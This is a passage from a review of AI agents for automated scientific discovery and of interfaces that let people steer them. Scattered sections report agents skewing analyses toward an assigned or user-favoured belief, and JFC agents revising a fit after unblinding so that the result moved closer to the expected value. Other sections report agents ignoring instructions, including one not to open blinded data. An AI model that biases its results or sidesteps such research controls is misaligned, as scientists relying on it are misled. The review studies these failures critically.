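where the sum covers the k most similar hypotheses already tested, with k = 25, and "sim" compares their embeddings. If a new question about anaesthetics scores 0.80 and one about infections scores 0.30, the system tests the one about infections.

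### Finding duplicates

A restatement can still get past both steps. Suppose the agent has run only one test on infections and confirmed, as expected, that diabetics have more of them. A reworded version barely changes the model's belief, so the filter keeps it. Its similarity score is also low, because 24 of its 25 nearest neighbours are about something else.

The remedy is a duplicate check that Agarwal and colleagues had built for the original AutoDiscovery. It arranges hypotheses by the similarity of their embeddings. Starting with the closest groups, it gives an LLM a representative hypothesis from each of two groups, broken down into context, variables and relationship, and prompts it several times to judge whether the two hypotheses are equivalent. It merges the groups if more than 70% of the answers are "yes".

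Human annotators from the team examined 120 pairs that the procedure had grouped together and agreed that about 91% were duplicates. Every pair came from within a group, so the check measures wrong merges but not missed duplicates. The definition of a duplicate is also strict. The contexts must be identical, so the same comparison in women and in the over-75s counts as two hypotheses, even if a surgeon would consider the second redundant.

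The original system ran this procedure once, at the end of the search, which shortened the reviewer's list but did not reduce the number of tests. The 2026 version runs it during the search and discards any candidate that matches an earlier hypothesis, without testing it.

With all three changes and the new reward, the search found 30.62% more surprises under updated beliefs than the original search did. The reported gains imply an increase from about 134 to 175 per 500 tests. Duplicate removal accounts for about half of this increase, because the full method found only 13.37% more surprises than the original search with duplicate removal. Removing any one of the three changes reduced the number of surprises found, but going back to the old reward made little difference.

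The comparison favors the new method because the same model, reading the same kind of retrieved findings, both filters the candidates and later classifies results as surprising. No people rated the extra results. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, proposed the hypotheses, and removing duplicates may help less with newer models that produce fewer of them.

### Choosing a varied shortlist

A program can also reduce repetition when it chooses what to show the reviewer. *DiSARM* (Liu and Kashima, 2026) does this for association rules, such as "customers who buy cereal also buy milk". A conventional program finds rules in 70% of the data, and the system drops those that fail a significance test on another 10%. An LLM then rates each remaining rule for surprise from 1 to 5. The system picks ten rules that are both surprising and different from each other, and the researchers test these on the last 20% of the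 data.

The last step uses a determinantal point process, a method that scores a whole set of items at once. For two rules, the score is

q₁² × q₂² × (1 − S²),

where q₁ and q₂ are weights based on the rules' surprise rankings and S is their similarity. Two identical rules have S = 1 and score zero, however surprising they are.

DiSARM's settings strongly favour variety. The squared weight is about 2.72 for the top-ranked rule and 1 for the bottom-ranked one. If one rule is already on the shortlist, adding a near-copy (S = 0.9) from the top of the ranking multiplies the score by 2.72 × 0.19 = 0.52, while adding a very different rule (S = 0.2) from the bottom multiplies it by 0.96. The very different rule therefore gives a higher score, even though it is the least surprising in the list and the near-copy is the most surprising.

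Liu and Kashima compared DiSARM with other methods on three sets of shopping records. The table shows the range of averages across the three sets. A different LLM judged surprise. Variety runs from 0 (the same products in every rule) to 1 (no products in common).

| Method | Surprise (1–5) | Rules confirmed on new data | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by strength of association | 1.00–1.40 | 92–100% | 0.74–0.90 |
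| LLM asked for surprising rules | 3.38–4.28 | 2–44% | 0.95–0.99 |
| DiSARM | 1.64–2.78 | 74–100% | 0.93–0.97 |

An LLM asked directly for surprising rules produced the most surprising and usually the most varied list, but most of its rules failed the significance test on new data, partly because it saw only a sample of the transactions. Pairing products at random would also produce a surprising and varied list. DiSARM's rules were much more reliable, although most were fairly predictable. The judge's surprise ratings correlated well with human ratings of 170 rules (r = 0.72), but nobody rated whether a shop could use the rules.

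### Getting varied proposals from the model

Filters and shortlists can only choose among the ideas the model proposes. Juneja, Jain and colleagues (2026) observe in *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery* that a model asked for its next hypothesis gives the most probable continuation, usually a small adjustment to the last experiment. Their system, ARTS, asks the model for several candidates with a probability for each, and a separate program draws one at random according to those probabilities. The separate program is needed because a model asked to sample from its own list tends to pick the first item. As the search gets deeper, ARTS asks for less probable ideas.

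Juneja and colleagues labelled 111 proposals from 15 runs by hand. Of the proposals from ARTS, 45% opened a completely new line of inquiry, compared with 3% for AIRA, another tree-search agent, and none for MLEvolve. ARTS and MLEvolve differed less in how many of eight broad types of idea they tried, averaging 4.43 and 4.05 per run. Yang and colleagues found that MLEvolve's methods were far from human ones, so an agent can apparently start with an unusual approach and then keep to it.

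ARTS had the best result on 16 of 22 machine-learning tasks. Without the list of candidates, its score (where 1 matches the best human result) fell from 0.809 to 0.506 on one hard task and from 0.887 to 0.614 on another. ARTS also benefits from reading the logs of earlier experiments to see why they did badly. In a task on classifying brain activity, two follow-ups to a promising method made the results worse. AIRA moved on from the same type of method, but ARTS found in the logs that training had stopped too early, kept refining the method, and got the best result of any system. Returning to an old idea can therefore be worthwhile if it was poorly tested the first time.

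### Variety without relevance

None of these methods identifies which parts of a dataset matter. After 100 tests on anaesthetics in the hip data, the candidates least similar to earlier tests might be about hospital meals or the measuring rod, and an agent guided by the similarity score would test those next. In 2025, Agarwal and colleagues also argued against relying on diversity alone, because some regions of a large search space are much more likely than others to contain discoveries.

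The results of Yang and colleagues support the same conclusion. MLEvolve, which departed furthest from human methods, had the worst average ranking of the six agents. None of the 23 solutions that fell outside the known designs ranked in the top quarter for its task. Those tasks had scores, so it was clear when an unusual method performed poorly. When an agent explores hospital records without such a score, a person who knows the field has to recognize when a new line of inquiry isn't useful.

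## Letting a person choose the direction between rounds

One way to use that person's judgment is to have the agent work alone on one hypothesis, then stop while the person chooses the next. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on AI agents in scientific teams, people using early automated research systems only set the question and evaluated the final output. In between, the agents decided when to persist with a line of inquiry, and some decided badly. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports that agents committed to unpromising approaches too quickly, even though the researchers had asked them to explore for at least 48 hours before writing a paper. Another agent could waive this minimum if it judged the exploration sufficient.

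Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, describe a system from Stanford University that returns the decision to a scientist after every round.

### What happens in a round

Each DiscoveryAgent round tests one hypothesis. A director agent reads the hypothesis, a description of the data and the findings so far, then sends requests to other agents one at a time. Most requests go to an execution agent, which writes and runs code and returns a short summary. The rest go to agents that search the web, review literature or fetch data from specialist databases.

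Suppose the hypothesis is that patients who stand on the day of hip surgery go home sooner. The director might first request a simple comparison of hospital stays between patients who stood that day and those who didn't. If those who stood went home sooner, it might ask whether they were already younger or healthier, whether the difference appears in every hospital, and whether it holds under a different statistical model. Queen and colleagues found that the director generally began with a first test like this, then looked for other explanations of the result. A reviewer agent criticizes the work at intervals.

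The director can stop once it has enough evidence. Otherwise, it continues up to a limit of 10 or 25 requests, depending on the study. Its instructions restrict it to analyses that bear on the hypothesis, so it should not switch from early standing to blood-pressure readings halfway through a round.

This cycle of requests is the inner loop, and an outer loop links the rounds. When a round ends, the system clears the director's conversation and adds the findings, including negative ones, to a plain-language memory report. Three agents update this report. The first merges the old report with the new findings and tries to keep every detail. The second marks passages that could be shorter and rates the risk that each cut would lose information, and the third makes only the low-risk cuts. Queen and colleagues divided the work because a single agent that both merges and shortens tends to drop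 details and overgeneralize. Separate notes describe the code so that later execution agents can reuse it.

### The scientist's options

Before the next round, another agent reads the memory report and proposes several hypotheses, each with a justification and a plan for testing it. The scientist can then do one of four things:

- accept a proposal
- edit it
- send it back with written feedback, for the agent to revise or replace
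- write a different hypothesis

The scientist can also add general guidance, such as an instruction to avoid causal language, and can ask an audit agent about the earlier work before deciding.

After the round on early standing, the agent might propose testing whether the effect is weaker in diabetics, whether patients who had surgery after 1 March are taller, and whether patients who stand early report less pain. A surgeon can reject the second proposal without running any code. The surgeon might also change the third from pain to falls, because patients who stand too soon could fall, and the ward would need to know about that risk before changing its routine.

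DiscoveryAgent also has an autonomous mode, in which the agent's own proposal goes straight to the director. Researchers can therefore compare runs with and without a person.

### Steered and autonomous runs on proteins

Queen and colleagues made this comparison on ProteinGym, 217 laboratory datasets that measure how amino acid changes affect a protein's function. Each run had to produce a model that predicts these effects. The score for a dataset was the Spearman correlation, which compares the predicted ranking of the changes with the measured one and is 1 when they match exactly. In the steered run, a machine-learning scientist with experience in protein modelling chose the direction between rounds.

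The steered run's model had a median correlation of 0.551, compared with 0.531 for the autonomous run's model. It did better on 134 of the 217 datasets (p = 0.00062 for the difference). The two models ranked second and third in a comparison that included 106 published predictors and the other agents' models.

At the scientist's direction, the agent trained a model directly on the measured effects of mutations, while the autonomous agent combined scores from existing models. The scientist's choice plausibly helped, but the small p-value shows only that one finished model predicts better than the other across these proteins. There was only one run of each kind and one scientist, so the test cannot separate the effect of steering from the ordinary variation between runs.

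That variation could be large enough to matter. Suppose the median correlation varies between repeated runs of the same system with a standard deviation of 0.02. Two such runs would then differ by at least 0.02 almost half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage of 0.02, the researchers would need about 17 runs of each kind.

The two runs also used different models to write the code. The autonomous run used Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the steered run used the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 for eight of its eleven rounds. This might have mattered, since a simple coding agent in the same paper scored 0.505 with Sonnet and 0.530 with Opus. That gap was not statistically significant, but it is larger than the one between the steered and autonomous runs. Queen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't attribute the difference between the runs to steering alone, because the models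 and budgets also differed.

Even a clean comparison on ProteinGym would provide little evidence about domain relevance, because the benchmark supplies both the question and the score. The case studies in which experts had to decide which questions were worth asking are more informative, but they have no autonomous runs for comparison.

### An astronomer and an economist

An astronomer used DiscoveryAgent to estimate galaxies' distances and identify nearby ones from images and brightness measurements. Over 16 rounds, the agent trained 190 versions of the model. In the early rounds, the astronomer repeatedly had to restate the objective, mainly to clarify whether finding nearby galaxies or estimating distances took priority. Several sophisticated methods failed, while a small model that used only five brightness measurements did surprisingly well. In round 9, the agent introduced a model that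 combined these measurements with the images. After that, the astronomer mostly interpreted results, chose follow-ups and judged when to stop.

A version of the combined model separated nearby from distant galaxies with a score of 0.971 on new data, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An earlier published classifier scored 0.951.

The astronomer reports that autonomy within rounds reduced approval fatigue, the tendency of people who must approve every small step to start approving without looking. This may be because the astronomer made only 15 decisions about direction, whereas approving each request separately could have required up to 170 approvals over the 16 rounds, given the limits on requests. However, nobody measured fatigue.

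The economist had a harder time with a run that began with no data and an open-ended instruction to find economically interesting patterns in the American Community Survey, a large US household survey. In the first round, the agent found that homeowners in hurricane-prone states spent a larger share of their income on insurance. By the sixth round, the economist had narrowed the question to Florida, where the median annual premium rose from $1,400 in 2018 to $2,200 in 2023. A follow-up analysis showed that the poorest quarter of homeowners spent 6.6% of their income on insurance in 2023, up from 4.9% in 2018. For the richest quarter, the share rose from 1.0% to 1.2%.

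These findings agree with earlier national studies, so they are not especially surprising, but they matter to anyone assessing whether people can afford a home. The economist wanted a description of what had happened, but the agent kept trying to make causal claims, and the economist had to correct it repeatedly between rounds. The survey can show that premiums rose, but it cannot separate the effect of hurricanes from that of lawsuits, insurers' own rising costs or insurer failures.

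Queen and colleagues attribute this to the language models' tendency toward causal analysis. The type of task probably also contributed to the contrast. The astronomer's agent could score each model on held-out galaxies and discard poor models during a round. The economist's agent had no such score, so only the economist could tell that an analysis was going in the wrong direction, usually only after the round had finished.

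### What a decision between rounds can miss

A third expert, a computational biologist, compared the work to supervising an early-stage graduate student. The agent carried out well-defined analyses competently, but its hypotheses often needed substantial editing before they addressed a meaningful biological question. It also tended to run many statistical tests and emphasize whatever passed a strict threshold.

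The biologist's run used data from an experiment that switched off thousands of genes, one at a time, in human immune cells. In round 5, after several negative results, the agent proposed that "relay genes", which respond to many other genes and influence many others, are more often linked to autoimmune disease. The data supported this, and a reanalysis with fixed definitions found the link again. The agent came up with the idea, but the expert had to recognize that it deserved several more rounds.

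For comparison, Queen and colleagues asked Claude Code for 100 hypotheses about the same data. Only one hypothesis combined the two properties of relay genes, and DiscoveryAgent's analyses did not support that hypothesis's prediction. This result favours testing ideas over several rounds, but it doesn't isolate the effect of steering, because Claude Code had no earlier test results to use when it listed its hypotheses.

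The same run shows the main weakness of acting only between rounds. An expert can read a sensible summary and pick a sensible next hypothesis but still build on a faulty result. In round 3, the agent had to group related genes and did so by the first letters of their names. This put every gene beginning with "CD" in one family, although genes that share a prefix are not necessarily related. The mistake compromised the round's conclusion, but only an audit after the run revealed it.

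### Choosing an outline before the details

A person can also intervene before anyone tests a hypothesis. An and Yang (2026), in *MOOSE-Copilot*, describe a system that builds hypotheses from published papers and leaves the testing to others. It first produces rough outlines, or skeletons, and then searches for the details. A finished hypothesis is

h_f = {h_c, d₁, …, d_m},

where h_c is the skeleton and each d is a change that adds, specifies or removes a detail. For the hip data, a skeleton might be that early standing shortens the stay. The details would include how early, for which patients and after which operations.

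The useful details depend on the skeleton. If the agent spends an hour working out the best time for patients to stand and then switches to anaesthetics, most of that hour is wasted. MOOSE-Copilot therefore lets an expert choose a skeleton before the detailed search begins. The expert can also suggest a starting idea, comment on drafts, or send a detailed hypothesis back if the work reveals a problem with its skeleton.

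An and Yang tested this on 51 published papers. They gave the system each paper's research question and measured recall, the share of elements in the paper's actual hypothesis that the system recovered. An LLM with access to the correct answer acted as the expert. It could criticize drafts but was told not to reveal the answer.

| Who chose the skeleton, and what feedback followed | Recall |
|---|---|
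| The system, no feedback | 12.74% |
| Simulated expert, no feedback | 18.26% |
| Simulated expert, one round of ordinary feedback | 21.98% |
| Simulated expert, four rounds of ordinary feedback | 20.99% |
| Simulated expert, one round of strong feedback | 23.10% |
| Simulated expert, four rounds of strong feedback | 26.96% |

Choosing the right skeleton raised recall by more than two fifths. When the system chose its own skeleton, adding details did not help, since the exploratory stage alone had reached 15.37%. Extra rounds of feedback helped only when the feedback was good.

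An and Yang point out that these figures are an upper bound on what a person could achieve. A real scientist doesn't know the answer and may reject the right skeleton because it looks odd. The experiment shows that the choice of skeleton matters, but not how well experts choose.

### Redirecting Kosmos during a run

The first version of Kosmos did not let users choose a direction between rounds. White, Skarlinski and colleagues (2026) recall in *How We Built Kosmos* that users gave it one prompt and it then worked for days. When asked whether it was safe to take two tablets of the allergy drug Claritin in one day, it used patents and clinical trial results to build a complex model of how the body processes the drug. A person watching could have stopped this within minutes.

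In May 2026 Edison Scientific announced a version of Kosmos that discusses the approach with the user, shows its progress on a web page and responds to feedback while it works. A user can have it explore ten hypotheses at once, then change the subject by telling it to start a new project. The company also advertises that Kosmos "steers investigations mid-run, branches hypotheses". Kosmos is the subject of that sentence, so the claim covers the agent's own changes of direction as well as those a user requests.

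Steering during a run lets the user stop a mistake before it uses up the budget, but only if the user is paying attention at the right moment. A system that stops between rounds waits for the user's input. White and colleagues report no test of whether feedback made Kosmos's findings more relevant, and the product page doesn't include one. The company gives one example of steering, in which Edison Scientific research staff directed Kosmos through developing a model that reads drawings of molecules.

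### A single gate in particle physics

Particle physicists use human approval for another purpose, to guard against bias. An analyst who sees the result after every change of method may unintentionally stop making changes as soon as the answer looks right. Physicists therefore blind the analysis by hiding the data that would reveal the result until they have settled on a method. Revealing those data is called unblinding.

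Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, built this practice into a system called JFC, short for Just Furnish Context. JFC receives a short request, for example to measure how strongly the Higgs boson shows up in decays to tau particles, and plans the whole analysis itself. It works in three stages:

1. The agents develop the method on simulated data.
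2. They try it on a random 10% of the hidden data.
3. They run it on all the data.

Agents review one another's work throughout. One reviewer sees only the physics question and the draft, not JFC's own rules, so it judges the work as an outside referee would. Another compares the draft with the field's conventions and with published analyses. A third checks plots and numbers for impossible values, such as a negative count of particle collisions. An arbiter agent reads all the reviews and sends the work back until the serious problems are fixed.

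JFC halts for human approval only after the second stage. It gives a physicist a summary of the method, the reviews and the results from the 10% sample. The physicist can approve, request changes or stop the analysis.

Moreno and colleagues compared nine of the system's measurements with published values, and eight agreed to within two standard deviations. Some of these agreed partly because their uncertainties were so wide. One example is the Higgs measurement, which also changed after the gate. The agents were measuring the signal strength, which is 1 if the Higgs boson behaves as standard theory predicts. When they unblinded the data, they obtained 0.34 ± 1.20. They then changed how the fit handled the largest background, the collisions that imitate the signal, and obtained 1.20 ± 1.13. The published value is 1.01 ± 0.41.

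The change was defensible, because the first fit had assumed an arbitrary 35% uncertainty for the background, while the second used a direct measurement that the agents had made but not yet connected to the fit. But the change came after unblinding and moved the result closer to the expected value, which blinding is meant to prevent. The first result was already compatible with 1, given its large uncertainty. Moreno and colleagues describe the correction as a success for the agent, but add that a human reviewer should check how much such a result depends on assumptions about the background. A second gate, triggered by any change of method after unblinding, would have required a person to make that check.

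The blinding also depends on the agents following an instruction not to open the hidden data. Moreno and colleagues report that agents tend to ignore instructions buried in a long context. Blocking the agents' access to the data until a person approves would be safer.

JFC's gate does more to ensure that the answer is valid than that the question is relevant, since the physicist has already chosen the question in the prompt. This makes sense in a field that largely agrees on which quantities are worth measuring. In open-ended exploration of hospital records, a single gate near the end would come too late to stop the agent from spending most of its time on irrelevant topics such as measuring rods.

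### Letting the agent keep its own list of open questions

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, try to improve the agent's choice of direction without involving a person. Their system, EpiCompass, keeps a tree of hypotheses and records whether each experiment supports, contradicts or is neutral toward each one. An LLM uses these labels to assign the hypotheses probabilities that add up to 1. The system also records unexplained results and unexplored directions.

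For each new hypothesis, the LLM proposes four candidates and selects one based on how well the evidence supports it and whether it opens a useful direction. Before submitting its final answer, the agent must review the whole tree and may run more experiments.

Yu and colleagues tested EpiCompass on simulated problems with hidden correct answers. In NewtonBench, agents look for altered laws of physics, and in ActiveSciBench-Chem, for the law that governs the speed of a chemical reaction. The table shows how often EpiCompass found the exact law, compared with the best of three other methods, which included an adapted version of POPPER.

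| Language model | NewtonBench: best other method | NewtonBench: EpiCompass | Chemistry: best other method | Chemistry: EpiCompass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 53.7% | 60.9% | 75.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 44.2% | 53.0% | 87.7% | 90.1% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.0% | 72.1% | 70.4% | 85.2% |

On a third benchmark, about the motion of objects in invented worlds, EpiCompass reduced prediction errors by at least 84%. But with two of the three models, its written explanations of the laws scored slightly lower than those of the best other method. Explanations matter in data analysis because people often need to understand a relationship before they can act on it.

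The researchers also examined why runs went wrong. With EpiCompass, the agent recognized contrary evidence but kept its belief in 9.5% of NewtonBench runs, down from 15.7% without it. The agent explored too narrowly or missed a relevant direction in 14.8% of runs, down from 16.9%. With 243 runs of each kind, that second change is a drop from 41 runs to 36, which could easily be chance. EpiCompass therefore seems better at getting agents to revise their beliefs than at helping them find new directions, the part that a person takes over in DiscoveryAgent.

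None of these benchmarks tests whether an agent can choose a relevant question, because each supplies a question worth answering. In the hip data, the unexplained jump in patients' heights after 1 March would belong on a list of open questions. An agent that follows such a list might investigate the measuring rod thoroughly, even if the result has no bearing on the purpose of the analysis.

*The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a system that can run autonomously or with human steering. It recommends using autonomous runs to screen many directions, then having people steer the most promising ones. For the hospital data, the agent could run overnight, and in the morning a surgeon could pick two results to pursue. The surgeon would still have to sort through the overnight results, so the time saved depends on how well the agent ranks them.

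### Whether experts steer toward what they already believe

An expert who controls every round may keep choosing hypotheses that fit a favourite theory and drop lines of work that threaten it. In Evans's survey, scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own, which gives some reason for concern.

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents the same data and question but opposite beliefs, for example about whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. They did not instruct the agents to reach a particular conclusion. The two groups' first-round results were nearly identical. Over ten rounds, each group increasingly chose analyses that favoured its assigned belief, and the gap between the groups' results widened again when the agents selected one result to report.

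A scientist who picks the next hypothesis after seeing each round's results is in a similar position, although a DiscoveryAgent user sets only the direction, while the agents in this experiment brought their belief to every modelling choice. The direction can still express a preference, and *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) warns that models can shift their analytical conclusions toward a user's goals even when they resist the user's stated beliefs. An economist who writes that the aim is to show how hurricanes raise premiums may therefore bias the agent's analysis as well as its question.

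Agents can also show confirmation bias without a person directing them. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) examines this bias in how language models choose which evidence to test. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) found that a wrong starting hypothesis led some models to retrieve or open less of the evidence against it, while others read the evidence and still kept the error. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a more blatant case, in which an agent used data it had generated itself to conclude that no model could exceed 85% accuracy on a task. The agent considered whether its data were unrealistically hard but dismissed the possibility, even though an earlier, easier version of the data had produced 100% accuracy.

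Some evidence also suggests that strong preferences about direction are compatible with honest testing. In *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) stored one researcher's scientific taste in a database and used it to guide an agent working on navigation for four-legged robots. They then ran the same system without the database. Before each experiment in both runs, the agent had to write down a prediction and the result that would refute it, and it could not change either afterward. The agent refuted about three quarters of its hypotheses in each run.

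The stored preferences changed what the agent explored. For example, only the guided run tried methods that adjust a trained robot controller while it is in use. But the newly trained controller with the best score came from the unguided run. This was again one run of each kind, and a database of preferences cannot become attached to a theory as a person can. A direct test would have experts with opposing beliefs steer the same agent on the same data and compare the results, but none of these studies did that.

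Locked predictions would be easy to add to a system like DiscoveryAgent. A surgeon who believes in early standing could choose to investigate it in the next round, but would first have to write down what would count against the idea, for example a difference of less than half a day among equally ill patients. The surgeon's interests would then influence the choice of question but not the standard for judging the answer.

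## Watching and correcting an agent while it works

A scientist who steers between rounds can correct a mistake only after the agent has built on it for a whole round. Most agents show their code, commands and output as they work, but people find this stream hard to follow. In the first study for *Reconstructing Trajectories as Storylines*, an anonymous conference submission, eight people made slides about smartphone sales with Manus, a general-purpose agent. Its log had entries such as "reading CSV with 1,031 rows", while the participants wanted to know why one brand outsold another. They sat idle for 74% of the time the agent was working, and five of the eight noticed only at the end that the work had gone off course.

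Suppose an online shop gives an agent 40,000 customer records to find out what keeps customers active. At step 3 of 12, the agent defines an active customer as anyone with an open account, which covers 38,000 people. The marketing team means anyone who has bought something in the last 90 days, which covers 22,000. The code runs without errors, and the agent spends the remaining nine steps analyzing the wrong group. To catch this, someone who knows what the shop means by "active" has to see the definition in plain language, preferably before step 4.

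### Editable assumptions

*Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024) describes an early attempt to make such definitions visible. Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues first watched 15 people analyze data with ChatGPT and a plug-in that ran its code. Of their 301 prompts, 106 were attempts to steer the work, including 36 that corrected an assumption ChatGPT had made. Another 76 explored the data and 57 checked results. Participants did all of this in one conversation and often wished for an undo button.

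The researchers then built two interfaces that present the model's assumptions as editable text. Stepwise handles one subgoal at a time. It lists the assumptions and planned actions, waits for the user to edit or accept them, then writes and runs the code. Phasewise covers the whole task in three phases: assumptions about each relevant column, a plan in ordinary language, and the code. When a user edits an early part, the system sends the model the edited text and regenerates everything below it.

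Eighteen people who regularly analyzed data tried both interfaces and a plain chat version, doing two 15-minute tasks on each. The researchers had chosen tasks that the AI always got wrong without help. Participants felt more in control with Stepwise and Phasewise and found it easier to step in and fix mistakes. But they did not complete more tasks or work faster. The average times were about 9 minutes with chat, 10 with Stepwise and 11 with Phasewise, and the differences were not statistically significant.

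In 31 of the 108 attempts, participants said they had finished while an error remained, even though the researchers had told them to find errors. This happened 13 times with chat, 10 with Phasewise and 8 with Stepwise, a difference that could be due to chance. Making assumptions editable therefore does not ensure that people notice the wrong ones.

Changing an early assumption erased any edits the user had made further down, so some participants avoided it. The model sometimes failed to apply an edit. Several participants wanted to see a result before they judged the assumptions behind it, and Kazemitabaar and colleagues suggest that tools attempt the whole task first and offer detailed corrections afterwards.

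### AdaLens: steering several analyses at once

The Stepwise system pauses at every subgoal, which would be tedious in a run that pursues several lines of inquiry for hours. *AdaLens* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps working while the analyst watches. An orchestrator agent writes plans and sends each one to a worker agent, and the workers run in parallel. Each worker writes and runs code, then condenses the results into a summary and several "atomic insights", which are single observations such as a trend or an outlier. The orchestrator reads these before writing the next plans.

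The main screen shows a storyline that runs from left to right. Each plan starts as a card and becomes a summary card when the worker finishes. Each data column appears as a line connecting the findings that use it. Columns used in more findings have larger labels, so an analyst can see what the agent is concentrating on without opening any code. Clicking on a finding shows the code, output and plots behind it.

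Analysts steer by selecting items on the storyline.

| Action | Effect | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Focus or Ignore | Gives selected findings or columns more or less attention | Next step |
| Elaborate | Requests a deeper explanation of one finding | Next step |
| Create | Adds a plan the analyst has written | Current batch or next step |
| Pause or Launch | Suspends, starts or resumes a plan | During the run |
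| Modify | Changes the wording of a pending or paused plan | When the analyst relaunches it |
| Terminate | Stops a plan permanently | After its current operation |

For the actions in the first two rows, AdaLens drafts an instruction from the selected item and adds it to the orchestrator's context. Plans already under way continue. The other actions, except Create, control an individual plan directly.

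In one case study, a sports analyst explored tracking data from a single NBA game. He knew which parts of the table were uninteresting, so he told the system to ignore two columns of ball coordinates and focus on a summary about blocked shots between Andrew Bogut and LeBron James. All the plans in the next round concerned those two players. One finding was that the blocks were more common in the first period than in the third. He used Elaborate on it, which tells the agent to look for a finding's mechanism and root causes. But one game contains few blocked shots between any two players, so the difference could easily be chance. Elaborate makes it quick to pursue interesting findings, but also to pursue noise like this.

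The user study had 12 students, who spent 15 minutes on set tasks and 10 minutes exploring freely. They gave AdaLens an average of 87 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. During the free exploration, nine of them used Focus or Elaborate to follow up something that interested them. All 12 thought it would suit long analyses better than chat, but the study had no second system, so they were comparing it with their memories of other tools. Two pointed out that steering well still meant keeping up with the agent. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they need to test longer runs, and a 15-minute task cannot show whether users would still be paying attention after six hours.

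### MUSE: turning a complaint into an instruction

Unlike AdaLens, which was built together with its own agents, *MUSE* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a "meta-agent" that explains and helps correct another agent's work. In the prototype, that agent is Claude Code, whose instructions divide a task into seven stages, from understanding the objective to writing a report. After each stage, MUSE converts the log into five levels of detail: a title, a short summary, a list of sub-steps, the detailed actions, and the raw code and output. The user moves between levels with a slider.

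MUSE also checks every finished stage against a list of common faults and attaches a warning if it finds one. The paper illustrates this with an invented sales manager who wants to forecast demand. The agent deletes every row with a missing value, including early sales records that might still be useful, and a warning appears on that stage. The manager can ask why, then click "Revise" and choose from three suggested repairs. MUSE combines the chosen repair, the warning and the stage's position in the workflow into an instruction that makes the agent redo the work from that stage onward and overwrite the outdated files. The manager doesn't have to find the faulty line or explain what happened before it.

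The evaluation had fifteen participants in three groups of five. One group saw raw logs. Another saw layered summaries and warnings like MUSE's, but had to make repairs without its help. Each person had two prediction tasks of up to 30 minutes.

| | Raw logs | Summaries and warnings | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average time per task | 26.2 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 17.0 minutes |
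| Average number of warnings fixed | No warnings shown | 0.8 | 2.8 |

The researchers checked the data preparation, model and evaluation in every analysis, so the first row measures correctness as well as completion. But with only ten tasks per group, a gap as large as nine versus five would arise by chance about 14% of the time. People using MUSE were significantly faster than those using raw logs, but not significantly faster than those using the summaries. MUSE users also fixed more warnings but did not complete more tasks correctly, so the extra fixes may have been minor.

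The types of warning matter more for relevance. Unverified assumptions about the columns accounted for 56% of the warnings. Participants left most warnings about the meaning of the data unresolved and requested only two revisions for them, compared with seven for warnings about validation methods, such as testing a model on only one split of the data. The developers had built in an instruction to use a single split, so some of these seven revisions corrected that default.

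Chen and colleagues suggest that people act on warnings that have an obvious fix and neglect those that require domain knowledge. The choice of participants probably contributed to this. One was a physicist who had to predict which customers would cancel a phone contract, and who may have had no way to tell whether the agent had understood a column correctly. Participants also trusted the results more with MUSE, which could be a problem because they used its verification tool only five times across the ten tasks.

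### Short artifacts for domain experts

Domain experts may not want to read even a summary of every stage. In *More Than "Means to an End"*, Sivaraman, Vossler and colleagues (2026) recommend building the workflow around a few "intermediate artifacts". These are short representations of the AI's analytical choices that a domain expert can read and correct without technical training. The developers decide in advance which choices the expert needs to see.

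The first example is HACHI, a system that builds medical prediction models from doctors' notes. The team used it to predict traumatic brain injury. An LLM proposes simple concepts, such as whether the patient has recently had surgery, and labels each note accordingly. A basic statistical model then makes predictions from the labels. Clinicians can inspect the concepts, the labelled notes and the model's performance.

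Reviewing these artifacts exposed three problems:

- The concept "brain bleed" was highly predictive because some notes contained information from after the diagnostic test. The team removed those cases and started again.
- Some concepts captured how doctors write. One recorded whether a note mentioned the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, when what mattered was whether the score was abnormal.
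- The model performed much better at one hospital campus than at another (0.93 against 0.71, where 0.5 is chance), so the team changed its objective to make performance more equal.

Each round took the team one to two hours, and performance improved over successive rounds. These are the most substantial corrections in any of the studies here, because they changed what the model was predicting from and whom it served. The study had no parallel run without clinicians, so the size of their contribution is unknown. They also could not edit a concept's definition directly and had to make changes through HACHI's main prompt.

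The second example, Tempo, extracts data from health records. Its assistant turns a request into a short query in TempoQL, a language designed for clinicians to read. LLMs were 2.5 times as likely to write a correct query in TempoQL as in SQL, the usual database language, so designing for human readers can also help the model. But a clinician who reads a correct query may still not notice that it leaves out a relevant data field.

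Sivaraman and colleagues suggest choosing artifacts by considering how an experienced person would do the task, which choices depend on values or expert intuition, and where a different answer would change the problem. The definition of an active customer is a good candidate because changing it changes the question the whole analysis answers.

### NarraSteer: a map of what the agent has explored

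NarraSteer, built by the researchers who watched people sit idle while using Manus, shows an agent's progress on a disc. The data column of most interest is at the centre and the others are around the edge. Each analysis appears as a point on the line between the centre and the column it examines, so an empty line means the agent has not yet explored that column. The analyst can drag a path through possible next analyses, check the filters on each and have the agent follow it.

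Sixteen people explored the same agent's work using both the disc and a tree diagram, for about ten minutes each. Ten of them redirected the agent during a run when using the disc, compared with five when using the tree. Data stories made with the disc contained an average of 6.4 insights, compared with 5.7 for the tree, and experts rated the two sets about equally logical. But the system counts any sufficiently strong statistical pattern as an insight, so a higher count does not necessarily mean more useful findings.

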